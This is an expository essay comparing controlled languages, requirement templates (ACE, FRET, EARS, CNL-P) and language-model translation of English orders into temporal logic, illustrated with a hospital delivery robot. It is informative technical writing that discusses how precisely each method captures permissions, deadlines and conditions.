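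ACE has the word "may" for permission, but Fuchs and colleagues state that "may" and "should" have no general semantics and that different domains can interpret them differently. "If a nurse consents then Rover may enter the ward" is grammatical, and the parser puts Rover's entry in a DRS labelled MAY. Even if an engineer defined MAY as a grant of permission, the sentence would not forbid Rover from entering without a nurse's consent.

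Fuchs and Schwitter banned modal verbs such as "must" and "might" in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, the paper that introduced the language. They argued that these verbs express vague degrees of certainty and suggest that the writer doesn't clearly understand the situation. That is reasonable advice for describing how a cash machine works, but an order needs words for what the recipient must do and may do.

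Time is similarly hard to express in ACE. Verbs are in the present tense, so a writer cannot distinguish a nurse who has consented from one who is consenting now. ACE has no function word for "until" followed by a clause, so it has no direct counterpart to the LTL formula ¬`ward` W `ok`. A writer can add "until" to the vocabulary as a preposition, as in "until noon", but the parser would record it as a label with no temporal meaning. In an example from Fuchs and colleagues, a customer enters a card "in a bank in the morning", and the bank and the morning get the same kind of condition.

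In early versions of ACE, Fuchs and Schwitter had the order of sentences determine the order of events, and Schwertel lists this among the interpretation rules. The rules for version 6.7 do not include it. The later DRS notation represents "The screen blinks and John waits" as two events, without specifying which comes first.

A determined writer can treat times as things and give them names:

```
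If a time Y is after a time X and the ward is open at X
and it is not provable that the ward is not open at Y
then the ward is open at Y.
```

If "open" means that Rover has permission to enter, this rule makes permission last. If a nurse says "fine" at nine o'clock, the permission still holds at noon unless the system can prove that it has ended. *The Law of Inertia and the Frame Problem in Attempto Controlled English* (Fuchs, 2021) uses rules of this form to express that things stay as they are until something changes them. The writer must also state that noon comes after nine, because ACE has no built-in clock. By this point the hospital worker is doing much the same work as someone writing temporal logic, but with longer sentences and no temporal operators.

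### ACE among other controlled languages

Kuhn surveyed 100 controlled languages based on English and scored them from 1 to 5 on four scales. Precision is how far a text's form alone determines its meaning. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state, judged by features such as negation and general rules. Naturalness is how much the language reads like ordinary English. Simplicity depends on how many pages an exact and complete description of the language would take, so it measures how hard the language is to implement more than how hard it is to learn.

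| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ASD Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ACE | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

ASD Simplified Technical English is a language for the aerospace industry. Its writers follow about 60 rules, one of which is to use each word only with the meaning approved in a dictionary. They can still express anything, and the result reads well, but a program cannot interpret it reliably. At the other extreme, Sowa's syllogisms allow only a few sentence patterns, such as "Every A is a B" and "Some A is not a B". Their meaning is completely fixed, but they cannot express relations between things, such as a robot carrying a sample.

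ACE falls between the two. It has the same expressiveness score as first-order logic, and its naturalness score reflects sentences that look like English but form clumsy, repetitive texts. Across the languages in the survey, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive, with a rank correlation of −0.66.

None of the four scales measures whether a language suits orders. Ford's Standard Language, which engineers use to write instructions for assembly plants, scores only 3 for precision and 1 for expressiveness. But all its sentences are commands, such as "Obtain engine block heater assembly from stock", and Ford's software can work out the required parts and labour times from them. It may well be the better choice for a factory that needs fixed steps and no conditions.

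### Whether an accepted sentence has one meaning

The Attempto Project states in both its interpretation rules and its 2008 course slides that each ACE sentence has only one meaning, although the same sentence may have many when read as full English. The parser will always produce the same DRS from the same text, but a nurse who reads the text without knowing the rules may interpret it differently.

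An untrained reader may misunderstand an ACE sentence without noticing. By Kuhn's definition, a naturalness score of 4 means that English speakers can grasp the essence of a sentence without training. That holds for many ACE sentences, but hardly for "A cat is an animal", which nearly everyone would wrongly take to be about all cats. Fuchs and Schwitter themselves say that people need training before they can use a controlled language.

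The rules can also resolve an ambiguity that a person would have asked about. In one of the manual's examples, the text mentions a blue ball and then a red ball before John sees "the ball". In ACE this means the red ball, because it was mentioned last. Suppose the hospital's text mentions a large lab and then a small lab, and the worker writes, "Rover, take the samples to the lab!" A porter would ask which lab, but the parser picks the small one, and Rover takes the samples there unless the worker notices the choice in the paraphrase.

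ACE's designers decide the rules and can change them between versions. Under Schwertel's proposal for adding plurals to the language, "A girl lifts three tables" would not have specified whether she lifts them together or one at a time. Under the ACE 6.7 rules, a sentence of this form describes a single act on a group.

The parser produces only a logical structure, even for someone who knows every rule, and the writer is responsible for what the words in it mean. Fuchs and Schwitter leave it to users to check whether a word such as "lab" has several senses, and Kuhn deliberately excludes grounding, which ties words to particular things in the world, from his precision scale. ACE therefore cannot determine where the ward begins or who counts as a nurse.

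ACE also leaves some of the logic open, which is why Kuhn gives it 4 for precision and not 5. Many conclusions that involve plurals or modal verbs depend on assumptions that the definition of ACE does not supply. If Rover takes a group of two samples to the lab, a program needs such an assumption to conclude that the first sample is in the lab. Kuhn notes that different tools can therefore use ACE with semantics that are not fully compatible. Two robots could parse the hospital's order identically but reach different conclusions about whether they had carried it out.

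## Sentence templates for robots, requirements and language-model prompts

Attempto Controlled English can describe almost any subject, but it has no temporal operators and few rules for commands. A language built for one job can cover fewer subjects and handle timing and commands better. Its designers choose the few sentence forms the job needs, leave blanks for the writer to fill, and give each form one logical meaning. The hospital worker could probably use such a language to tell a robot when to stay out of the ward, though not to describe the lab's equipment.

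### Structured English for robots

Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published an early language of this kind, a structured English for robots, in 2008. A later version became part of LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), an open-source toolkit that generates robot controllers from structured English or temporal logic.

The writer first names the regions on a map, the things the robot can sense and the actions it can take. These names become atomic propositions. The grammar has sentences for goals ("visit all checkpoints"), for safety ("avoid the kitchen") and for conditions ("if" and "if and only if"). The writer can group regions with "any" and "all" or locate them with "near" and "between".

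Suppose the writer has defined `labs` as a group of two regions, `path` and `blood`. We can translate "Visit all labs" in two steps. "All" expands into one goal per region, so the sentence becomes "visit `path` and visit `blood`". "Visit" then becomes G F, which gives

G F `path` ∧ G F `blood`.

G F `path` means that at every moment, the robot is either at the pathology lab or will visit it later. The robot therefore has to keep returning to both labs forever. If it stops at each lab once and then parks at its charger, it violates the specification. This meaning suits a patrol robot, but a worker with two samples to deliver would expect "visit" to mean one visit.

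A rule for the ward might be "If you are not sensing `ok` then avoid the ward." The "if" becomes an arrow, and because the rule applies throughout the run, G goes in front:

G (¬`ok` → ¬`ward`).

LTLMoP's formula also contains "next" operators, because the robot senses and moves one step at a time. The simplified version is equivalent to the earlier formula G (`ward` → `ok`), so permission ends as soon as the nurse stops giving it. The template determines this, though the writer may not have thought about it.

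The writer can also state assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that a nurse will keep giving permission from time to time. The formula has the form "assumptions → duties", so the robot doesn't have to fulfil its duties if an assumption is false. According to *Provably-correct robot control with LTLMoP, OMPL and ROS*, the resulting controller guarantees that the robot will complete its task if the task is feasible, and the toolkit gives feedback when there is no such guarantee.

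### FRET and its fields

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is for engineers who write requirements for aircraft, spacecraft and other critical systems. Its language, FRETish, has one general sentence form with several fields. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, use the example of an aircraft that must raise a warning within three seconds of coming too close to another:

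| Field | What it specifies | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes in which the requirement applies | In flight mode, |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | when `horizontal_distance` ≤ 250 & `vertical_distance` ≤ 50 |
| Component | What has to comply | the aircraft shall |
| Timing | When the response is due | within 3 seconds |
| Response | What has to be true | satisfy `warning_alert` |

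FRET builds the formula from these fields. The scope marks the start and end of each stretch of flight. The condition defines a trigger, which is a moment when the other aircraft comes within both distances, or is already within them as flight mode begins. The timing and response then add a deadline. If we write T for the trigger and leave out the scope, the result is

G (T → F[0,3] `warning_alert`).

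With the scope included, the requirement no longer applies if flight mode ends before the three seconds are up. An aircraft triggers the requirement only when it enters the danger zone, so one that stays there needs only one warning.

The writer can omit the scope, condition and timing, in which case FRET applies defaults. Small changes in wording can therefore have large effects. The table below gives four FRETish versions of the ward rule, in which `!` means "not". I have worked out the formulas from the translation rules in

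 Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*.

| FRETish sentence | Formula | When Rover may be in the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever `!ok` Rover shall immediately satisfy `!ward` | G (¬`ok` → ¬`ward`) | Only while a nurse is giving permission |
| Upon `!ok` Rover shall immediately satisfy `!ward` | (¬`ok` → ¬`ward`) ∧ G ((`ok` ∧ X ¬`ok`) → X ¬`ward`) | At any time except the first moment of each period without permission |
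| Rover shall before `ward` satisfy `ok` | ¬`ward` W (`ok` ∧ ¬`ward`) | At any time after the first permission |
| Rover shall satisfy `!ward` | F ¬`ward` | At any time, as long as it is outside at least once |

"Whenever" covers every moment when the condition is true, while "upon" covers only the moment it becomes true. In FRETish, "if", "when" and "where" are synonyms of "upon". So a worker who starts the ward rule with "if", as in LTLMoP, gets the second version, which accepts the trace `{} {ward}`, where Rover waits outside for one moment and then drives in without permission. The last version is weak because FRET treats a missing timing as "eventually".

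A NASA tutorial similarly turns the English requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude "whenever altitude hold is selected" into a FRETish sentence with "if" and "always". In FRET, "always" applies from the trigger to the end of the scope, which here is the whole run, so the autopilot would have to keep holding altitude after the pilot switched altitude hold off.

FRET at least applies its rules consistently. Conrad and colleagues used a proof checker to show that a FRETish sentence and the formula FRET generates from it accept the same traces. Their proof covers formulas that refer to earlier points in a finite run, which suit programs that monitor a system as it operates. Mavridou and colleagues later added "whenever" and probabilities, which raised the number of field combinations from 160 to 560. They tested the new formulas on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and found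 that an early version of their formulas failed to enforce some requirements if the mode they applied to never ended.

The fixed form also limits which requirements can be expressed. Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation company. Most of the others involved an "until" with a time limit or a time window that opens later, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units".

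Filling in the fields forces engineers to make decisions that the English left open. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. FRETish has no field for "timely", so they wrote "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. An expert who had run dressing experiments advised them on these limits and spent about ten hours with them clarifying the requirements. Some requirements were duplicates and others had to be split, leaving 117 distinct FRETish sentences. The industrial partner in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a paper on an aircraft engine controller, valued FRET for the same reason, saying that "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

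### EARS and coding agents

Other templates fix the outline of a sentence but leave its contents in ordinary English. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at Rolls-Royce introduced the best-known set in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009). *EARS-Requirements* lists five forms, shown here with examples for the hospital:

| Form | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword | Something that always applies | The robot shall keep the samples below 8 °C. |
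| WHEN | An event | When a nurse presses the call button, the robot shall go to the desk. |
| WHILE | A state | While no nurse is giving permission, the robot shall stay out of the ward. |
| WHERE | An optional feature | Where the robot has a cooled compartment, the robot shall carry the samples in it. |
| IF … THEN | Something unwanted | If the lab is locked, then the robot shall return the samples to the desk. |

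Writers can combine the forms, as in "While the robot is charging, when a nurse presses the call button, the robot shall …". WHEN introduces an event and WHILE introduces a state, much as "upon" and "whenever" do in FRETish, which borrows ideas from EARS. The IF form prompts writers to consider failures, such as the locked lab that the original hospital order left out. In the 2009 case study, EARS improved on a conventional text specification.

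But EARS has no required field for timing, and its blanks can be filled with any English. The WHEN example doesn't specify how soon the robot must set off, or whether it should first finish a delivery. An engineer could define a stricter version and translate it into logic, but the template alone doesn't determine a formula.

EARS gained a new use in 2025 with Kiro, an AWS programming tool in which an AI agent writes software from a specification. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, the tool helps turn a vague request into a file of EARS requirements, followed by a design and a list of tasks. The requirements follow the pattern "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". One example requires the system to show error messages beside the relevant fields when someone submits a form with invalid data.

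Such requirements can still be ambiguous, although the documentation calls them unambiguous. The example doesn't define "invalid", and if two dates on a form contradict each other, either or both could be the "relevant" field. The pattern also uses the same keyword for conditions and events, which EARS separates. Still, the sentence names a trigger and a visible result, so a developer can write a test for it and may notice a mistake before the agent writes any code. Kiro has since added a check for ambiguous requirements.

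### A grammar for prompts

*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CNL-P ("Controlled NL for Prompt"), a controlled language for language-model prompts. CNL-P divides a prompt into labelled blocks that cover the model's role, constraints, data types and variables, and a "worker" block that sets out the steps of the task. Steps can include conditions, loops, requests for input and calls to other programs.

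The grammar is strict about the blocks but not about the sentences inside them. A constraint consists of a name, a colon and a description, and the description can be any string of words:

```
[DEFINE_CONSTRAINTS:]
Ward: Stay out of the ward unless a nurse says it is fine
[END_CONSTRAINTS]
```

The ward rule is therefore valid CNL-P with all its original ambiguities.

CNL-P's error checker converts a prompt into a tree of its parts, then checks the tree for problems such as variables of the wrong type. Xing and colleagues tested it on 47 prompts with deliberate errors of 14 kinds. It identified every error and raised no false alarms, whereas GPT-4o, given the same job, correctly located and explained 76.6 percent. GPT-4o repeatedly missed one error in which a variable held the country code "JP" but the program receiving it accepted only five other countries. The checker's perfect score is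 less impressive because its designers also chose the kinds of error, but an ordinary program is clearly suited to checking a value against a list.

The evidence that CNL-P improves a model's answers is weaker. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 50 examples from each of six classification tasks. They wrote the instructions in plain English, in CNL-P, and in two looser prompt templates called RISEN and RODES. The models followed CNL-P without an explanation of it, but performed only about as well as with plain English. The tasks had standard answers, so they are a poor test of whether CNL-P helps when an instruction has several plausible meanings.

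In another experiment, the researchers converted 93 public prompts into CNL-P, RISEN and RODES. GPT-4o rated all the results, and six people rated a sample of 30 prompts in each format. All groups of raters preferred CNL-P for its modularity and ease of maintenance, but the two people without a technical background found it harder to read. The raters judged the prompts as documents and did not assess how a model responds to them.

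### Compiled and model-interpreted templates

LTLMoP and FRET compile sentences into formulas using fixed rules, so the same sentence always yields the same formula, and a writer who is unsure what "upon" means can look it up. With CNL-P, or an EARS requirement that a coding agent reads, a language model still interprets the words. If a company switches to a new model, its FRETish requirements keep their meaning, but its agent may start treating different form entries as "invalid".

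A template that a language model interprets can still help people write more complete orders, and a program can check the parts that the grammar fixes. The model decides how to interpret the rest, even when capital letters and square brackets make the instruction look like code.

In *IMPROMPT*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) say the difficulty arises because prompt languages, unlike ordinary programming languages, have no fixed set of low-level instructions to compile into. They designed a small prompt language and two ways of running it. One turns the whole program into a single prompt and restricts the form of the model's output. The other gives the model one step at a time, while a separate program tracks the order of the steps and chooses the branches.

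Their example is a program that assesses whether a use of copyrighted material is fair. It prompts the model to classify the new work as "highly transformative" or not, then branches on the answer. In the step-by-step version, fixed rules guarantee that a "true" leads to the right branch. But whether a work counts as highly transformative still depends on the model's output, so a single program can combine compiled control flow with conditions that the model interprets.

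The same division can occur in a robot with a fully compiled order. If a language model sets `ok` based on what the nurse says, whether "I suppose so" counts as permission depends on the model. This is another reason to prefer a button at the ward door.

Compiled templates can also work with language models. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating free English into FRETish and then into logic was more accurate than translating it directly into LTL. The model writes a FRETish sentence that an engineer can read and correct, and FRET translates that sentence into logic using fixed rules.

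## How hard restricted languages are to learn and write

Engineers need to read FRETish to correct a model's FRETish sentences, and to write it if they work without a model. Experiments suggest that people learn the reading quickly but have much more trouble with the writing.

### Learning time

ACE's developers say that one or two days are enough to learn its rules, though using it well takes longer. This estimate is based on their experience rather than an experiment. The available measurements cover simpler languages and much shorter training.

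*ROILA* (Mubin, 2011), a doctoral thesis on languages for talking to robots, describes an easy case in which 40 Dutch children aged 9 to 12 played a card-guessing game with a robot cat. They could use only fifteen Dutch sentences, such as the Dutch for "I think higher", and had three minutes to study them. Only three children forgot a command so completely that they could not go on, and the children's average rating for mental effort was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But some children used single words instead of the full sentences, and a hidden person controlled the robot, so no machine had to understand the children.

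Learning a language with a grammar takes more than memorization. Williams and colleagues (2014), in *How Easy is it to Learn a Controlled Natural Language*, taught OWL Simplified English to two experts in the Web Ontology Language (OWL) and four novices. OWL is a formal language for describing categories and their relations, and OWL Simplified English is a controlled language for it. The participants watched three short videos, each followed by a ten-minute exercise in which they turned an encyclopedia paragraph about acids into the controlled language. In less than an hour, the experts produced 22 and 30 sentences. Three of the novices produced between 13 and 19, and the fourth produced 3.

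All six quickly learned the pattern "A [class] is a [class]". The researchers think the experts did better mainly because they were used to breaking knowledge into formal statements, not because they learned the grammar better. If that is right, the ACE developers' estimate may be accurate for learning the rules but still be a poor guide to how soon a hospital worker could write a correct order.

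### Reading controlled English

Part of Kuhn's definition of a controlled natural language is that speakers of the base language can understand its texts "intuitively and correctly", at least to a substantial degree. He tested this for ACE in *The Understandability of OWL Statements in Controlled English* (2013). He showed 64 participants diagrams of people, objects and the relations between them, and asked whether statements about each diagram were true. Some statements were in ACE and others in a simplified version of a standard OWL notation, in which "Every nurse checks a sample" would be roughly `nurse SubTypeOf checks some sample`.

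Participants judged statements in ACE more accurately than those in the competing notation, needed less time and preferred ACE. The diagrams made the comparison fair because neither language had to serve as the standard for the other. But the statements described fixed situations, with no deadlines, permissions or commands, and the competing notation already used English words, so we can't infer from the result how ACE compares with temporal logic.

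### Knowing what the grammar accepts

Readers of ACE see only sentences that the parser has accepted, but writers have to produce them, and knowing English is a poor guide to which ones will pass. For example, ACE lacks "unless", which a writer couldn't guess from English. The novices in the acid study ran into this writability problem repeatedly. They tried "A is B, so is C", joined two subjects with "and", and used plurals where the language requires a singular. One wrote "An acid tastes Sour and reacts with metals." The editor interpreted "reacts with metals" as the name of a single relation and treated the sentence as incomplete.

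Error messages appear only after the writer has made a mistake, and they have to explain a grammar that the writer doesn't know. Writers may also overlook them. The editor in the study showed feedback and the OWL statement under construction in one area, and an eye-tracker recorded where five of the participants looked during the first exercise. They spent 0 or 1 percent of their viewing time on that area. Williams and colleagues suggest moving it, and a message next to the faulty word might well work better.

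A predictive editor works earlier, by listing the words or sentence patterns that may come next. The four novices spent between 6 and 28 percent of their time looking at this list, while the one expert with eye-tracking data spent 1 percent, so the people who need the list seem to use it. It didn't prevent the errors above because this editor also let people type whatever they liked. A stricter editor could reject any word not on the list. Writers would then never produce an invalid sentence, but they might get stuck halfway through a sentence if no permitted word led to the meaning they intended.

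The most restrictive remedy is to have the program write the text. In a method called WYSIWYM ("What You See Is What You Meant"), the user builds up a meaning by choosing from menus, and the program displays it in English. In the hospital example, the program might first display "The robot avoids some place", and the worker would click on "some place" and choose the ward. The program produces only valid sentences. Williams and colleagues report that such interfaces have had some success with novices, though users can't type freely. They also point out that evaluations of controlled languages have mostly given people material that fits the language, such as a question already worded for conversion into a database query. Encyclopedia paragraphs and the orders hospital workers have in mind don't fit as neatly.

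None of these remedies stops someone from writing a valid sentence that means the wrong thing. The encyclopedia described tartaric acid as "used in baking", and one novice wrote "Tartaric acid is used only in baking." Most participants turned "commonly, acids can be identified as tasting sour" into a claim about all acids. The editor did not flag these errors because the sentences were valid. Its grammar is so permissive about names that it would accept "A because because is an of of of", which makes the class "because because" part of the class "of of of".

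The novices also left out facts that seemed too obvious to state, such as that a strong acid is an acid. To a program, `strong acid` is just a name. A worker who lets nurses give permission would also have to state that a ward sister is a nurse.

### Showing the robot instead

People can give examples instead of writing. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) compared the two in a box-packing experiment. They designed PARCC, a formal language for rules about where objects lie, such as "blue objects are north of red objects" or "every blue object touches another blue object".

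Thirty-five participants saw eight packed boxes that all obeyed the same twelve rules, but were not told the rules. Each participant then packed eight boxes the same way, described the patterns in plain English, and, after an introduction to PARCC, wrote them in PARCC. A program separately inferred rules from the boxes each participant had packed. The table gives the share of participants for whom each method captured the original rules, which I sorted into four groups of three.

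| Rules | Inferred from demonstrations | Plain English | Written in PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is north or east of which | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object fits into a corner made by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| The objects are inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

The program also packed one box using the inferred rules and another using the rules the participant had written. Participants tended to agree that the box packed with the inferred rules matched their own patterns, and to disagree that the box packed with their written rules did.

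The touching rule shows how a beginner can make a mistake in a formal language. In PARCC, the rule needs four alternatives, one for each side. A beginner might write only that every blue object touches another blue object on its north side. That rule is valid, but no box can satisfy it, because the northernmost blue object has no blue object north of it. The participants had only just been introduced to PARCC, so their scores show how hard it is for newcomers, not how well a trained packer would do.

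Plain English did better but also had gaps. Almost nobody mentioned that the objects go inside the box. A human packer would assume it, but a robot that followed the description exactly could leave everything on the table. Some participants wrote that objects "cluster" around a corner, by which some meant touching the walls and others meant only near the corner. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that matching a free description to a formal rule is partly a matter of judgment.

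The program that learns from demonstrations can mistake a packer's habit for a rule she wants followed, a weakness the table does not show. The program finds every rule, within a permitted form, that holds in all eight boxes. It then estimates how often a randomly placed object would satisfy each rule, and keeps the rule if the chance of all the objects satisfying it by accident is below 5 percent. Suppose a random object satisfies a rule 80 percent of the time, and each of the eight boxes has two objects that the rule covers. The chance that all sixteen satisfy it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 percent, so the program treats the rule as intended. This test filters out patterns that could easily arise by chance, but it does not filter out habits, so a packer who always starts on the left because she is left-handed may teach the robot to do the same.

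The participants were also copying patterns that the researchers had chosen, so the study is better evidence that demonstrations can transmit rules than that they reveal what people want. Exceptions would be harder to transmit. For example, a worker could lead the delivery robot around the ward eight times without conveying that it could go through with a nurse's permission.

### An invented language for speaking to robots

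If people have to learn something new anyway, they could learn a language designed around the machine's weaknesses. ROILA, the Robot Interaction Language, is an invented spoken language with words meant to be hard for a speech recogniser to confuse. "Go forward" is *kanek koloke* and "turn left" is *botama webufo*. ROILA falls outside Kuhn's definition of a controlled natural language because it isn't a restricted form of any one natural language.

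About 100 Dutch pupils aged 13 to 15 learned some 50 words of it in their science classes. They had three lessons of 100 minutes and seven homework exercises of about 20 minutes each, or a little over seven hours in all, including an exam. Mubin then invited 35 of them, chosen partly for their enthusiasm, to steer a Lego robot for ten minutes in ROILA and ten in English, with a list of the commands at hand. He analysed the speech of 24:

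| Average accuracy | ROILA | English |
|---|---|---|
| Words recognised | 63.6% | 44.7% |
| Whole sentences recognised | 54.7% | 42.6% |
| Intended command understood | 69.4% | 65.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third, which matters most to someone commanding a robot, was not. A recogniser that recognises only "left" in "turn left" has missed half the words but can still send the robot in the correct direction.

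The comparison also favoured ROILA in one respect, because the recogniser was trained on American speech and the pupils spoke English as a second language. Mubin chose them partly because native speakers would have biased the results towards English. The project's site, ROILA (2014), summarises a follow-up with three microphones and more complex phrases, in which the language did not outperform English.

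The journal article on the school experiment, *Improving speech recognition with the robot interaction language*, compares the learning effort with the gain in accuracy and concludes that ROILA would be worth learning for regular users. I think that is too generous, because the pupils' seven hours of learning produced no clear improvement in what the robot did. Speech recognisers have also improved enormously since, so ROILA now has less room to improve accuracy. The command *kanek koloke* also doesn't specify how far forward the robot should go, even when it is recognised perfectly.

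### Dijkstra's objection to natural language

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, thought formal notation was well worth the effort of learning. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s, he argued that formal texts are valuable because people can work with them by following a few simple rules, which exclude kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in a native language. He cited the history of mathematics, which in his account stagnated while people wrote it in words and advanced once they had symbols. He also doubted that a machine that accepted ordinary language would save labour, since a looser interface might create more work for both the person and the machine.

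One argument for natural language is that the people giving orders already know it. A nurse knows what the delivery is for and can explain it in English. If she has to use a notation she learned last week, she may leave out or distort something she could easily have said in English, as most of the box packers did with the touching rule. A machine that takes English can also ask her what she meant.

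Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as hard to build as to use. His doubt about building them is out of date, since coding agents such as Kiro write working software from English descriptions. The evidence on whether they are hard to use is mixed. The box packers' English was imprecise in the way he would have expected, but writing in PARCC did not prompt them to mention the inside of the box either. A formal grammar excludes badly formed statements, but it can still allow nonsense such as "A because because is an of of of". His main claim was about what trained people can do with a notation over years of reasoning, so experiments on people who first saw the notation that day cannot settle it. The two OWL experts wrote richer descriptions of acids, which fits his view, but two people are too few to confirm it.

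With a language model, the person giving an order no longer has to write it in a restricted language. The model can draft the ACE or FRETish sentence and try again if the parser rejects it. The hospital worker doesn't need to know that ACE lacks "unless". This removes most of the difficulty of writing in these languages.

It does not make checking easier. Someone still has to notice the "only" in "used only in baking", or see that "If a nurse does not consent" gives every nurse a veto. Checking may become harder. An engineer who fills in FRET's timing field has to decide on a deadline, but one who reads a finished draft can pass over "within 30 seconds" without asking where the number came from. Kuhn's results give some reason to hope that people can read such drafts accurately, but his participants had a diagram to compare each sentence with. The hospital worker has to compare the draft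 with what she wants, which she may not have fully put into words.

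## Translating free English into temporal logic

Many research systems translate ordinary English directly into LTL. The speaker doesn't have to learn a restricted grammar, but the program has to make every choice that the grammar would have forced her to make.

### Placeholders, pattern and grounding

Most of these programs work in three steps. Take the order "Visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2".

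In the first step, called lifting, the program finds the phrases that refer to things in the robot's world and replaces them with placeholders. It produces "Visit A and never enter B" and records that A stands for "street 5" and B for "parking lot 2".

The second step translates the sentence pattern. "Visit A" becomes F A, "never enter B" becomes G ¬B, and "and" joins them:

F A ∧ G ¬B.

The third step is grounding. The program looks up each recorded phrase in the robot's map and list of actions. If the map has entries called `street_5` and `parking_lot_2`, the result is

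F `street_5` ∧ G ¬`parking_lot_2`.

Lifting makes the second step easier because one pattern works for every pair of places. A model that learned the pattern from orders about kitchens can apply it to orders about parking lots.

Even lifting can go wrong. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there." The program must give "it" the same placeholder as the asset and "there" the same placeholder as the avenue. The paper also points out that a chatbot-style model may reword the sentence while inserting the placeholders. In one of its examples, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which the second step needed. The paper's own system avoids this by using a model that can only label the words of the original sentence, not rewrite them.

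Two systems from 2023 helped establish this division of labour. Earlier translators either accepted only structured English, as LTLMoP did, or needed new training data for each setting. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Lang2LTL, which grounds each phrase by comparing a numerical representation of its meaning with those of the entries on a map. It can match "the store on Main Street" to an entry called `walmart`. On maps of 21 cities, it was about 98 percent accurate both at finding names and at grounding them, but it did worse on formulas unlike those in its training data. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model trained on about 28,000 lifted sentences. The model translated 97.5 percent of test sentences correctly when GPT-3 had helped write them and 90.1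 percent when volunteers had written them.

### Prompting a large model

The simplest current design sends the order to a general-purpose language model, with instructions and a few examples, and asks for a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tried this with six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had each model translate each one five times. Depending on the model, between 63 and 83 percent of the attempts were correct.

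The models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17 percent of the attempts were correct. The models often wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed". That formula doesn't restrict what happens when either condition holds, so a system that always allows the override satisfies it.

The hospital's ward rule has the same form. Suppose the ward has an electronic door, and `unlocked` means that the robot can open it. A model that made the same mistake would write G (`ok` → `unlocked`). The door would then be unlocked whenever a nurse gave permission, but it could also be unlocked without permission. The rule needs the reverse implication, G (`unlocked` → `ok`). The two formulas look so similar that a hurried reader could approve the wrong one.

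The requirement with the second-worst results let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas covered only half of this rule. But every attempt was correct on a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, probably because it spelled out its trigger and its stopping conditions. Accuracy seems to depend more on how explicitly a requirement states its logic than on how complicated it looks.

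The models in this study also had to invent their own atomic propositions, and some outputs used one proposition for a successful connection and another for an unsuccessful one. LTL treats these as unrelated, so a formula could allow a connection to succeed and fail at the same moment. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of propositions in advance. A robot usually has such a list already, since its engineers must decide what it can detect.

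Language models often produce a different formula when asked to translate the same requirement again. GPT 5.2 had the best accuracy on single attempts, but when it translated the same requirement repeatedly, only 37 percent of the pairs of formulas had the same form. Some of the differences were harmless, because formulas with different forms can accept exactly the same traces. Others reflected different readings of the requirement, which is why some systems sample several translations and compare them.

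### Forcing the output through a grammar

A language model writes a formula one token (a symbol, a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from tens of thousands, and nothing prevents it from writing a malformed formula such as F ∧ `street_5`.

Grammar-forced decoding prevents the model from writing ungrammatical formulas. After each token, a parser works out which tokens could legally come next, and the program sets the probability of all the others to zero. After G, for instance, the model may write a proposition, a ¬, another temporal operator or an opening bracket, but not ∧. In GraFT, the translator that English's group built this way, the model chooses among at most 20 tokens at each step, compared with about 32,000 for an unconstrained model of the same type. GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid illegal tokens.

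Every formula GraFT produces is therefore well formed. When English and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, it was more than 99 percent accurate on each of three older datasets. But when they trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its accuracy was 63.2, 41.1 or 21.2 percent, depending on which dataset they left out. The grammar was equally strict in all these tests, so it cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

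Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, measured form and meaning separately. They gave small language models 70 requirements to translate. The figures for one of them, Mistral-Nemo, were:

| Set-up | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar described in the prompt | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| Grammar also enforced | 85.7% | 27.1% |
| Similar translated examples added | 92.8% | 67.1% |

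The middle row falls short of 100 percent because the enforcement tool does not guarantee a complete formula. More than half of all outputs in that row were valid formulas with the wrong meaning. The examples improved semantic accuracy much more than the grammar did.

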